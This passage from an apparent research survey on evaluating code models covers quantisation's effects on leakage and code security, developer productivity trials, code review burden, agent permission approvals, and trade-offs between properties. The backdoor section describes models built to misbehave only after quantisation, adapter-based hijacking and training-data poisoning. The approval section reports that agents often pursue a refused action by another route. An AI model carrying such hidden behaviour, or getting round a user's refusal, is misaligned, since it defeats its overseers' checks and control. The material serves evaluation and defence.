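The 8-bit change means that the attack ranks 11 fewer pairs correctly out of every 10,000. With 1,000 training snippets and 1,000 unseen ones, either score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, more than ten times the difference between them. The difference can still be statistically significant because the comparison is paired. A significant result of this kind shows that quantisation probably had some effect, but 0.11 points offers no practical protection. (The study also describes some p-values as negative, which is impossible, so its statistics deserve a second look.)

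The 4-bit result is large enough to matter, but it comes from one attack, which compares the model's loss with that of a reference model. Rounding errors may affect this comparison more than the loss itself. The attack that adjusts the loss for compressed size had a ROC-AUC of 67.40 against the same 4-bit model. An attacker who switched to it would do slightly better than the reference attack did against the original model. For this stronger attack, Haque and colleagues give an average reduction of only 1.1 per cent at 4 bits and 0.04 per cent at 8 bits.

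Quantisation can also reduce performance more than leakage. At 4 bits, Pythia-70M's CodeBLEU score fell by 6.6 per cent and its ROC-AUC by an average of 1.6 per cent. The quantisation method matters as well as the number of bits. At 8 bits, the same model's CodeBLEU score fell from 42.00 to 41.39 with static quantisation and to 36.00 with dynamic quantisation.

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger quantised model may be a better choice than a smaller one at full precision. Haque and colleagues compared Pythia-410M at 4 bits with Pythia-160M at 32 bits. The quantised model used 42 per cent less memory, with a CodeBLEU score of 42.41 against 42.49 and a ROC-AUC of 67.40 against 67.44. Both differences are negligible, so the gain in this example is the memory saved, although they present the result as a better balance of performance and privacy.

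### Performance, leakage and model size

Haque and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.996 between task performance and leakage across five full-precision Pythia models, and conclude that performance trades off against privacy. Even with only five models, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.94 to almost 1. But the models differ in size, which could explain the correlation, because larger models tend to write better code and to memorise more.

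Suppose performance and leakage each have a correlation of 0.998 with size, and no other connection. Their correlation with each other would then be

$$0.998 \times 0.998 \approx 0.996$$

which is the reported figure. The data therefore can't distinguish a direct link between performance and leakage from two separate effects of size. The correlation fell to 0.90 or less when the researchers added the other families, which differ in design as well as size.

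If better performance itself caused leakage, any improvement to a model would make it less private. If size causes both better performance and leakage, a developer might improve a model of fixed size with better data or training without increasing leakage. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could train several models of the same size to different levels of performance and measure leakage in each. Comparing copies of one model at different precisions also keeps the number of weights fixed, but rounding the weights can affect performance and leakage in separate ways.

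### Quantisation and the security of generated code

Afrin and colleagues compared 16-bit and 4-bit copies of six CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models on two sets of Python problems and two of Java. The average change in pass@1 across the 24 comparisons was zero, but individual results varied widely. All three DeepSeek-Coder models lost 4 to 6 points on HumanEval's Python problems, while two of them gained 13 points on a set of 53 Java problems. The models generated the programs at a fairly high sampling temperature, so chance may explain much of this variation.

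An automatic analyser flagged only five security-sensitive places in all the programs from the 16-bit models and seven in those from the 4-bit models. The researchers conclude that security "remains stable", but with so few cases, even a doubling of the true rate could go unnoticed. Most of the programming problems are short exercises that offer few opportunities for a vulnerability. A better test would measure secure-pass@1 for both versions of each model on a benchmark such as CWEval.

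Reviewers also rated the readability of 100 programs from the quantised CodeLlama-34B and found it poor in 27 of them. Afrin and colleagues suggest that quantisation makes code slightly less readable, but the reviewers didn't rate the original model's programs, so there is nothing to compare this figure with.

*Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of the software packages that models recommend, found some evidence of harm from 4-bit quantisation, but a neutral or slightly positive effect at 8 bits. At 4 bits, models invented more package names, and a larger share of the real packages they recommended had known vulnerabilities, especially with larger models. The vulnerability finding is less certain because the 4-bit models recommended few real packages. It also concerns outside software, so it doesn't show that the models' own code became less secure.

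### Backdoors that quantisation activates

An attacker can build a model that behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it. This is possible because rounding turns many different weights into the same stored number, so two models can differ before quantisation and be identical afterwards. In the 4-bit example above, 0.40 and 0.42 both become 2. The person who quantises the model may be innocent, and the user doesn't have to type a trigger.

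*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack on GGUF, a family of formats that many people use to run models on their own computers. The paper covers three models and nine versions of the format. In the insecure-code experiment, it reports a difference of 88.7 percentage points between the behaviour of the full-precision and quantised models. The full-precision model's benchmark results stayed similar or improved, so ordinary tests of the published original wouldn't reveal the attack. One malicious model could also work across all nine versions, so switching between them isn't a reliable defence.

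*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that puts the hidden behaviour entirely in a LoRA adapter, the small file of corrections that fine-tuning produces. The attacker doesn't change the trusted model or need to know how the victim will quantise it. A team that adds a stranger's adapter to a model it has already checked therefore has to test the two together.

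Quantisation can affect ordinary backdoors differently. *Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025) poisoned two models that write database queries and then quantised them. Quantisation made the attack less successful on CodeLlama-7B, particularly at 4 bits, but made no significant difference on Llama-2-7B. Because the results are mixed, quantisation can't serve as a defence against poisoning. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that researchers have evaluated most backdoor detectors only on full-precision models, so the detectors also need testing on quantised ones.

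Researchers are also developing ways to remove backdoors that quantisation activates. *ReQOR* (2026) uses the full-precision model's harmless behaviour as a reference for repairing the quantised copy. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) subtracts the change that quantisation causes from the weights. Both concern models that behave well at full precision, so the original model still needs to be checked separately.

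### What to test again before deployment

The tests should use the exact model file, adapter and software that users will run, and compare the results with those of the uncompressed model under the same settings.

1. **Correctness.** Run both models on the same tasks and set the largest acceptable loss in advance. Test a coding agent on whole assignments, because small errors can build up. If compression added a 0.2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it would ruin about 23 per cent of 130-step tasks.
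2. **Robustness.** Give both models the same altered inputs. If attackers can choose the input, include a search for damaging changes.
3. **Security of generated code.** Measure secure-pass@1 on tasks where a flaw is possible, and check whether recommended packages exist and have known vulnerabilities.
4. **Hidden behaviour.** Compare the two models' answers to ordinary prompts, looking for new vulnerabilities, unrequested content and unexplained refusals. Repeat any backdoor scan on the compressed model.
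5. **Privacy.** Repeat the extraction test and use the strongest available membership inference attack, which may not be the one that worked best on the original.
6. **Efficiency.** Measure memory, response time and energy on the hardware that users will have, since a smaller file doesn't guarantee a faster model.

A change of bit width, quantisation format or adapter produces a different model, so the tests have to be repeated after each one.

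## Testing usability and trust with developers

The tests described so far examine a model or its output. Usability also depends on the developer, who must phrase requests, check the answers and decide whether an agent may run a command. Measuring usability requires experiments with developers or records of their work.

### What each kind of study can show

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
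|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether the tool caused a difference | Trials are often short and small, and some people refuse to work without AI |
| Observation | How developers use suggestions and where they go wrong | Few participants, who know that someone is watching |
| Survey | Opinions, habits and work that leaves no record | People misjudge their own speed |
| Company telemetry (automatic records of activity) | Changes over months of real work | Developers choose when to use AI, and the records show activity rather than value |

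Self-reported speed can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20 per cent. In a May survey by METR (2026), the research organisation that ran this trial, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

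Observing developers is more useful for finding the causes of mistakes than for measuring how common those causes are. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), for example, combines interviews with coding sessions to study how 15 professional engineers approach security when they use an assistant. A study like this can reveal why someone overlooked a flaw, but 15 people are too few to estimate how often this happens.

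### Why accepted suggestions and merged changes are weak measures

Assistants can easily log how many suggestions a developer accepts, but the developer may later delete an accepted suggestion or take a useful idea from a rejected one. Developers also accept bad code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recorded how often programmers copied an assistant's output into their answers. By this measure, the assistant did best on a database task, where programmers copied the largest share of its output. But on that task, 36 per cent of those with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 per cent of those without it.

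Whether a project merges a pull request depends on people as well as code. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether they were merged, for both human-written and agent-written changes. The merge rate can also stay high because reviewers have become less strict.

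Counting merged lines can also mislead, because a model may use more lines than a person would for the same job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this means each researcher's output at least doubled, but only if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. That assumption can't be checked from the line count alone, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

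### Results from trials and telemetry

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial in which 95 programmers were asked to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8 per cent less time. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 21 to 89 per cent, so the trial is good evidence that Copilot saved time on this task, but it doesn't show precisely how much.

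Becker and colleagues studied more typical work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19 per cent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

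METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for the original developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and other developers declined to take part. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that were never submitted, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report the time each task took.

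Researchers who use telemetry don't have to persuade developers to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked staff to double their merged pull requests. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. This total includes changes unrelated to AI. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. They are more confident of the effect's direction than its size, because two alternative methods gave smaller average effects, one of them not statistically significant.

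He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, but the number of reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Counting reversals also misses faults that nobody noticed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. It also found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps.

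| Study | Work and tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* | One new program, with Copilot | 55.8 per cent less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Mature projects, mostly with Cursor | 19 per cent more time |
| METR | Open-source projects, with late-2025 tools | 18 or 4 per cent less time, neither significant |
| He and colleagues | One company, with Cursor and Claude Code | 2.09 times as many pull requests; 1.46 times after adjustment |
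| Demirer and colleagues | Public GitHub projects, with tools from autocomplete to agents | 180 per cent more commits; 30 per cent more releases |

### Why the results differ

The type of work probably explains much of the gap between the two early trials. A new web server has few hidden requirements, whereas a change to a mature project has to fit years of earlier decisions. The telemetry from He and colleagues supports this. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022 but by 12 per cent in older ones, where the increase wasn't significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause.

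Better tools probably account for some of the later gains. Demirer and colleagues attribute a 40 per cent rise in commits to autocomplete alone, and 140 per cent with interactive agents included. But newer tools don't guarantee a gain, since the developers who slowed down in 2025 had more capable models than the Copilot users in the early trial. Practice may also increase output. In He and colleagues' study, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and had nearly doubled after nine months. The models improved over the same period, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

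The choice of outcome can change the result even for the same developers. Demirer and colleagues explain the small rise in releases with a model in which people still have to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to replace human work at the next stage. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights gives

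$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where Y is finished output, X is the amount of code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If H stays the same and X rises to 2.8, Y rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the calculation shows how a large gain in coding can produce a small gain in finished software.

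### Whether assistance makes code less secure

In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, 33 people used an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 worked without one. About two-thirds were undergraduates. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks, but on average rated their answers as more secure on all five. Those who trusted the assistant most tended to write the least secure code. On a task about restricting access to files, people with insecure answers rated their trust at 4.0 on average, while those with secure answers rated theirs at 1.5.

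The statistical evidence for the security effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After accounting for differences in experience, the combined effect had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the effects on individual tasks was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Later experiments haven't confirmed that code assistants generally make code less secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers worked on one task with Copilot and another without it. Both tasks involved software libraries for secure connections or logins. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't significantly improve its security. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, although all 44 knew the researchers would assess it. Many believed their insecure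 code was secure, with or without Copilot.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 developers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The working programs averaged 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5 for security, respectively, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The trial can't rule out a useful improvement, however, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the paid version's advantage over no AI, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about zero to 0.9 points.

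The effect also varied by type of flaw. People using Gemini stored passwords insecurely in about 19 per cent of programs, compared with 40 per cent of those written without AI. But about 95 per cent of programs in every group lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, where another website sends requests in a logged-in user's name. AI assistance may help most with well-known precautions that a model usually includes unprompted.

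These experiments suggest that developers overestimate the security of their code, and that assistants that help them write working code don't reliably help them write secure code. They don't show that assistants became safer over time, because they used different people, tasks and models. None tested a current coding agent. An evaluator could repeat the experiments with agents, ask participants to estimate the probability that each answer is secure, and compare those estimates with the results of attacks on the code.

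Trusting a coding assistant is more dangerous when an attacker has tampered with it. Jost and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 30 professionals in which those using a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code.

### Whether highlighting uncertain code helps

An assistant could direct developers' attention to the parts of its code most likely to be wrong. The simplest method is to highlight tokens the model gave a low probability. But, as in the calibration tests, a high probability doesn't mean the code is sound. A variable name may also get a low probability simply because many names would work.

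*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compares this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers are most likely to edit. To find those tokens, the researchers had nine people correct flawed Codex programs. Another 30 programmers then corrected three of the same programs, each with a different type of display. The two highlighting methods marked about the same amount of text.

| Display | Average time | Average share of tests passed |
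|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 9.28 minutes | 38.3 per cent |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0 per cent |
| Tokens likely to need editing | 8.61 minutes | 50.0 per cent |

People worked significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. They were also faster with edit-based highlights than with none, but that difference was only marginally significant. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. A ten-minute limit probably reduced the differences in time, because 70 per cent of attempts without highlights or with probability-based ones reached it.

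The edit-based highlights relied on other people's corrections to the same programs, which a real assistant wouldn't have. A practical version would have to predict the errors in new code. Highlights might also discourage people from checking the rest of the code. In one program, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of nine people with the edit-based highlights left this error in, compared with two of 11 without highlights. These numbers are too small to show any effect.

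Tests of displays that highlight possible errors in generated code should include errors the highlights miss. They should also assess the finished code, as *HiLDe* (2025) does by counting vulnerabilities in programs written with a tool that displays alternative completions.

### How much review AI-written code receives

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up partly by having people review a smaller share of them. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with written human comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

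Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more comments. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, although changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. The agents may have received simpler tasks, which a comparison of averages doesn't account for.

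Estimates of missing review depend on which projects and changes researchers count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69 per cent of agents' test changes and 25 per cent of agents' bug fixes, compared with 8 to 14 per cent for human changes. Skipping review for test changes could be a sensible way to save effort if they carry less risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that 332 active repositories reviewed AI changes 3 to 12 percentage points less often than other changes, but the gap wasn't consistent when weighted by contributor.

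These studies measure waiting time, comments and approvals, which don't show how long anyone spent reading. A change can wait a day for a review that takes two minutes. An evaluator could measure the burden directly by using screen recordings to time how long developers spend writing prompts, waiting, reading and repairing code.

### When review cancels the time saved

Suppose a developer needs W minutes to write some code by hand. Getting a version from a model takes G minutes and checking it takes C. The version is usable with probability p, and otherwise the developer discards it and writes the code by hand. The expected time with the model is G + C + (1 − p)W, so using it saves time only if

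$$C < pW - G$$

If W is 60 minutes, G is 10 and p is 0.7, checking can take up to 32 minutes before the saving disappears. If p falls to 0.4, the limit is 14 minutes. A developer who does other useful work while the model runs can spend longer on checking, because less of G is lost.

A team also has to count the reviewer's time. Let A be the author's time for a change, including checking the model's output, and R the reviewer's time. If AI cuts the author's time by a share s, the saving disappears when review takes

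$$m = 1 + \frac{sA}{R}$$

times as long as before. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one to review, and AI halves the writing time. The total falls from five hours to three, so the team can complete 67 per cent more changes, not twice as many. The gain disappears if review takes three times as long. For a change that takes one hour to write and one to review, it disappears once review takes 1.5 times as long.

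The 20 per cent delay at He and colleagues' company is below both limits, but it includes waiting, so it can't be used for m. These formulas also omit the consequences of missed faults, so skipping review would always look efficient. If a review has a 5 per cent chance of catching a fault that would take 20 hours to repair later, it saves an average of one hour. A 30-minute review would then be worthwhile even though it reduces the number of changes the team can merge today.

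### Whether people read warnings and approval requests

A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command, edits a file or contacts a website. Frequent requests interrupt the developer, but approving actions automatically removes a chance to stop a harmful one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people sometimes don't understand permission requests and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings. Most of that research concerns other kinds of software, so the size of the effect in coding is uncertain.

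*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 (including some of the same reports), the approval request didn't give enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any command. The reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, because they don't include sessions in which nothing went wrong.

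An approval rate is also a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, since agents often try another way to do the same thing. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal.

Developers who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching its overall progress instead of judging each command. The data don't show whether they interrupt it in time to prevent harm.

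A sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, can make the agent both easier to use and safer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. The protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly, because the user no longer sees most of the actions inside it.

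Reducing the number of permission requests improves security only if the sandbox blocks dangerous actions, or if those actions still require approval and users read the requests more carefully. Suppose a user properly reads 10 per cent of requests when there are 200 and 50 per cent when there are 32. If the sandbox blocks nothing harmful, the user catches more harmful actions with the shorter list only if it includes more than 20 per cent of them (0.1/0.5). An evaluator can measure these rates by adding simulated harmful requests to ordinary sessions and recording how many users refuse them early and late in the session. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a user who refuses everything would reject every harmful request but get no work done.

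## Weighing the properties against each other

One version of a model is rarely best on every property. Hardening may make the code it generates more secure but break a few programs, and quantisation may save memory but make the model easier to mislead. The right choice depends on who will use the model and for what. Evaluators can choose using minimum thresholds, the Pareto front and weighted scores.

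### Thresholds, the Pareto front and weights

A threshold is the worst result that a user will accept on one measure, however good the other results are. Thresholds suit harms that nothing else can make up for, such as leaking a customer's password. They are less suitable for limits that a user can pay to raise. If a model needs 28 GB of memory and a firm's graphics cards have 16 GB, the firm may want to consider whether the model is worth the price of larger cards.

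One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. An evaluator can discard everything else without deciding how much security is worth in dollars. But with many measures, few options can be discarded. If two options' results were unrelated, the chance that the first beats the second on all d measures would be 1/2ᵈ, which is 1 in 4 for two measures and 1 in 256 for eight. Treating differences smaller than the margin of error as ties helps prevent half a point gained by chance from keeping a poor option on the front.

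A weighted score puts every measure on a common scale and adds them up:

$$W = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $s_i$ is the score on measure i and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights set how much of one property a user would give up for more of another, so different users can reasonably rank the same models differently. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 general language models on nine groups of safety, security and privacy tests. They then ranked the top 15 under six sets of weights, including one for code assistants that emphasised code security and robustness. Switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27 per cent of the pairs of models on average, and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places. With 10,000 random sets of weights, the broad tiers were stable but the order within each tier was not.

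The overall score is a plain average of the nine results, so it can hide a bad one. For example, Qwen3.5-27B came ninth overall with 76.3 out of 100. It scored 99.5 for resisting prompts designed to get around its safety training, but 48.4 for privacy.

### One model, three configurations and two users

All the figures in this table are illustrative. They describe a model with 14 billion weights in its original form, after hardening and after quantisation.

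| Property | Measure | Unchanged | Hardened | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tasks solved under all five rewordings | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| Security | Secure-pass@1 | 38% | 50% | 37% |
| Security | Injected instructions obeyed | 6% | 7% | 15% |
| Privacy | Training snippets extracted | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Explainability | Planted flaws that reviewers find with the model's explanation | 60% | 61% | 58% |
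| Efficiency | Memory | 28 GB | 28 GB | 9 GB |
| Efficiency | Price per task when hosted | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.20 |
| Usability | Developer's time per task, including review | 40 min | 40 min | 38 min |

Strictly speaking, all three configurations are on the Pareto front. If the evaluator treats differences of one or two points as ties, the hardened version dominates the unchanged one, which leaves two candidates.

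The first user is a firm that fine-tunes the model on private code and runs it on its own computers. It uses the model only for completion, so hostile instructions are a small concern. The firm needs a model that fits in 16 GB of memory, with an extraction rate of at most 1 per cent and a secure-pass@1 of at least 35 per cent. Only the quantised version meets all three requirements. If the firm bought graphics cards with more memory, the hardened version would also qualify, and the firm would have to decide whether 13 more secure programs in every hundred justify the expense.

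The second user is a team whose hosted agent reads bug reports from strangers. Suppose the provider offers all three versions. The team gives robustness a weight of 0.2, secure-pass@1 0.3, resistance to injected instructions 0.2 and price 0.3. It scores resistance as 100 minus the percentage of instructions obeyed, and price from 100 for a free task to 0 for one that costs a dollar:

$$\text{hardened} = 0.2(56) + 0.3(50) + 0.2(93) + 0.3(40) = 56.8$$

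$$\text{quantised} = 0.2(53) + 0.3(37) + 0.2(85) + 0.3(80) = 62.7$$

The quantised version scores highest, although it follows 15 per cent of injected instructions. Its lower price adds 12 points to its score, and its weaker resistance to injection subtracts only 1.6. With these weights, it would stay ahead until it followed about 44 per cent of injected instructions. If the team first rules out any version that follows more than 10 per cent, the hardened version is chosen instead.

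The scale can matter as much as the weights. If a price score of 0 meant two dollars instead of one, the hardened version would win by 65.8 to 65.7, with no change in the test results or the weights.

A team also needs to run enough tests to tell whether a model meets a threshold. If the hardened version's 7 per cent came from 14 successes in 200 attacks, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 to 11.5 per cent, so the true rate could be above the team's limit. With 35 successes in 500 attacks, the upper end of the interval would be just under 10 per cent.

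### Whether protections still work when combined

The firm would probably like a fourth configuration, hardened and then quantised. In the table, hardening adds 12 points to secure-pass@1 and quantisation subtracts 1, so simple addition predicts 49 per cent for both together. Only a test of the combined version can show whether this is right. The interaction between the two changes is

$$I = m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{hardened}} - m_{\text{quantised}} + m_{\text{unchanged}}$$

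If the combined version scored 42 per cent, the interaction would be 42 − 50 − 37 + 38 = −7 points, perhaps because rounding the weights erased part of the hardening. Because the calculation uses four measured rates instead of two, estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many tasks if the errors in the rates are independent.

In research on machine learning in general, *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing defences, distinguishes conflicts between defences from side effects, where a defence against one risk raises or lowers another. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) proposes a way to predict conflicts by checking defences in pairs. Five defences form 10 pairs but 32 possible combinations, so checking only pairs saves a lot of work. However, it could miss a problem that appears only when three defences are present.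 The method also ignores whether the protected model is still useful, and loss of function is often the main drawback of defending a code model.

The order of the changes also matters. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. Deliberate attempts to restore the forgotten material recovered more than 88 per cent of it. A team that unlearns a leaked key and then fine-tunes the model for secure coding might therefore restore the key, so it should repeat the extraction test after the last change.

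Differential privacy and low-rank fine-tuning can work well together. Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024), in *SoK: Reducing the Vulnerability of Fine-tuned Language Models to Membership Inference Attacks*, found that combining them gave the best protection of the training methods they compared. Low-rank fine-tuning can also limit the damage from the noise that differential privacy adds, because it trains fewer weights. The typical length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, while the clipping limit on each gradient stays the same, so training 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million makes the noise about 16 times shorter.

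### Robustness and privacy

Adversarial training may make it easier to tell what a model was trained on. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six methods of robustness training on models for tasks other than code, and all six increased membership leakage.

This happens because a model can learn to resist changes to its training examples without learning to resist changes to new ones. Suppose a model still answers correctly after the worst possible change for 95 per cent of its training examples but only 50 per cent of unseen ones. An attacker could alter each text in this way and guess that it was in the training data whenever the model still answered correctly. If half the texts came from the training data, the attacker would be right 72.5 per cent of the time. The attack would reveal little about the training data of an ordinary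 model that failed on nearly all the altered texts. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie many such side effects.

No known study has tested whether this happens in code models. The closest is *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023), which measured membership leakage in CodeGPT, a small early code model, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.98. Adversarial training could hardly raise that figure, so testing its effect would require a model that leaks less to begin with. The result could also differ for code, because a model that sees each program under many variable names might reproduce fewer programs word for word while remembering their logic better. A researcher could train the same model with and without altered examples, then run membership tests on original and renamed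 snippets.

Privacy measures might in turn weaken robustness. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) argues that current unlearning methods inherently do so. A single word from the forgotten material can make the model misbehave on a harmless question, much as a trigger activates a backdoor. The paper's method of using random perturbations reduced the problem without bringing back the forgotten material. The experiments didn't involve code, but if a firm made its model unlearn a key stored in `PAYMENT_API_KEY`, the model might start to fail on any program that uses that name.

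Catal and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects pass rates and perplexity, which don't show whether private training makes a model easier to fool or its code less secure. Security could suffer because private training mostly ignores rare patterns, so a model might fail to learn a rarely used safety check along with passwords in the training data. *PrivCode* (2025) gives a more pessimistic view of general usefulness than Catal and colleagues do, because privacy noise disrupts the structure of code. But it uses private models to write artificial training data and then trains a second model on that data, so quality can be lost at two stages.

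In principle, differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and even at ε = 1, the guarantee would allow that many documents to make an outcome up to $e^{250}$ (more than $10^{108}$) times as likely. The guarantee therefore offers no protection against an attack of that size. The clipping and noise might still weaken the attack, but that would need a test.

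### Whether explanations reveal training data

An explanation gives an attacker more information than an answer alone. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, infer membership or reconstruct private data. In one study, an attacker who could see gradients needed 10 queries to build a copy of an image classifier with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 1,000 for an attacker who saw only the answers.

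Explanations leak training data most directly when they show which training examples influenced an output. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a direct breach of the training data's privacy. A code assistant would cause the same kind of breach if it justified a suggestion by displaying the private file behind it, although code owners might welcome the feature as evidence of copying. Scores such as SHAP's reveal less, but *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) develops membership attacks on this type of explanation and considers whether differential privacy can stop them.

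To measure the risk from an explanation, a tester has to run the same attack with and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{success with the explanation} - \text{success without it}$$

Measuring how much explanations help an attacker requires keeping the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries the same. If an attack has a ROC-AUC of 0.66 with explanations and 0.60 without them, the explanations account for only 0.06 of the 0.16 above random guessing. Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies also change the attack method, which means those studies don't isolate the effect of explanations.

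The risk also depends on who can see the explanation. One that stays within a firm gives its developers little that they couldn't read in the code, but the same text in a public bug report could help an outsider. Even if explanations are turned off, an attacker can train a copy of the model and generate explanations from that. Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that worked against every attack and no type of explanation that was always unsafe. Most of the attacks target classifiers of images or tabular data, and no known study has repeated them on a code model.

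### The fifteen pairs

The six properties form fifteen pairs. In the table, "conflict" means that improving one property worsened the other in code models, and "support" means that both improved. "Untested" means that no known study measured both properties before and after a change.

| Pair | Relation | Strength of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | Mixed | Weak | Yang, Xu and colleagues, on renaming as a trigger |
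| Robustness and privacy | Untested | Moderate evidence of conflict in other models | *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* |
| Robustness and explainability | Untested | None | |
| Robustness and efficiency | Mixed | Moderate | Fang and colleagues; Awal and colleagues |
| Robustness and usability | Untested | None | |
| Security and privacy | Untested | None | |
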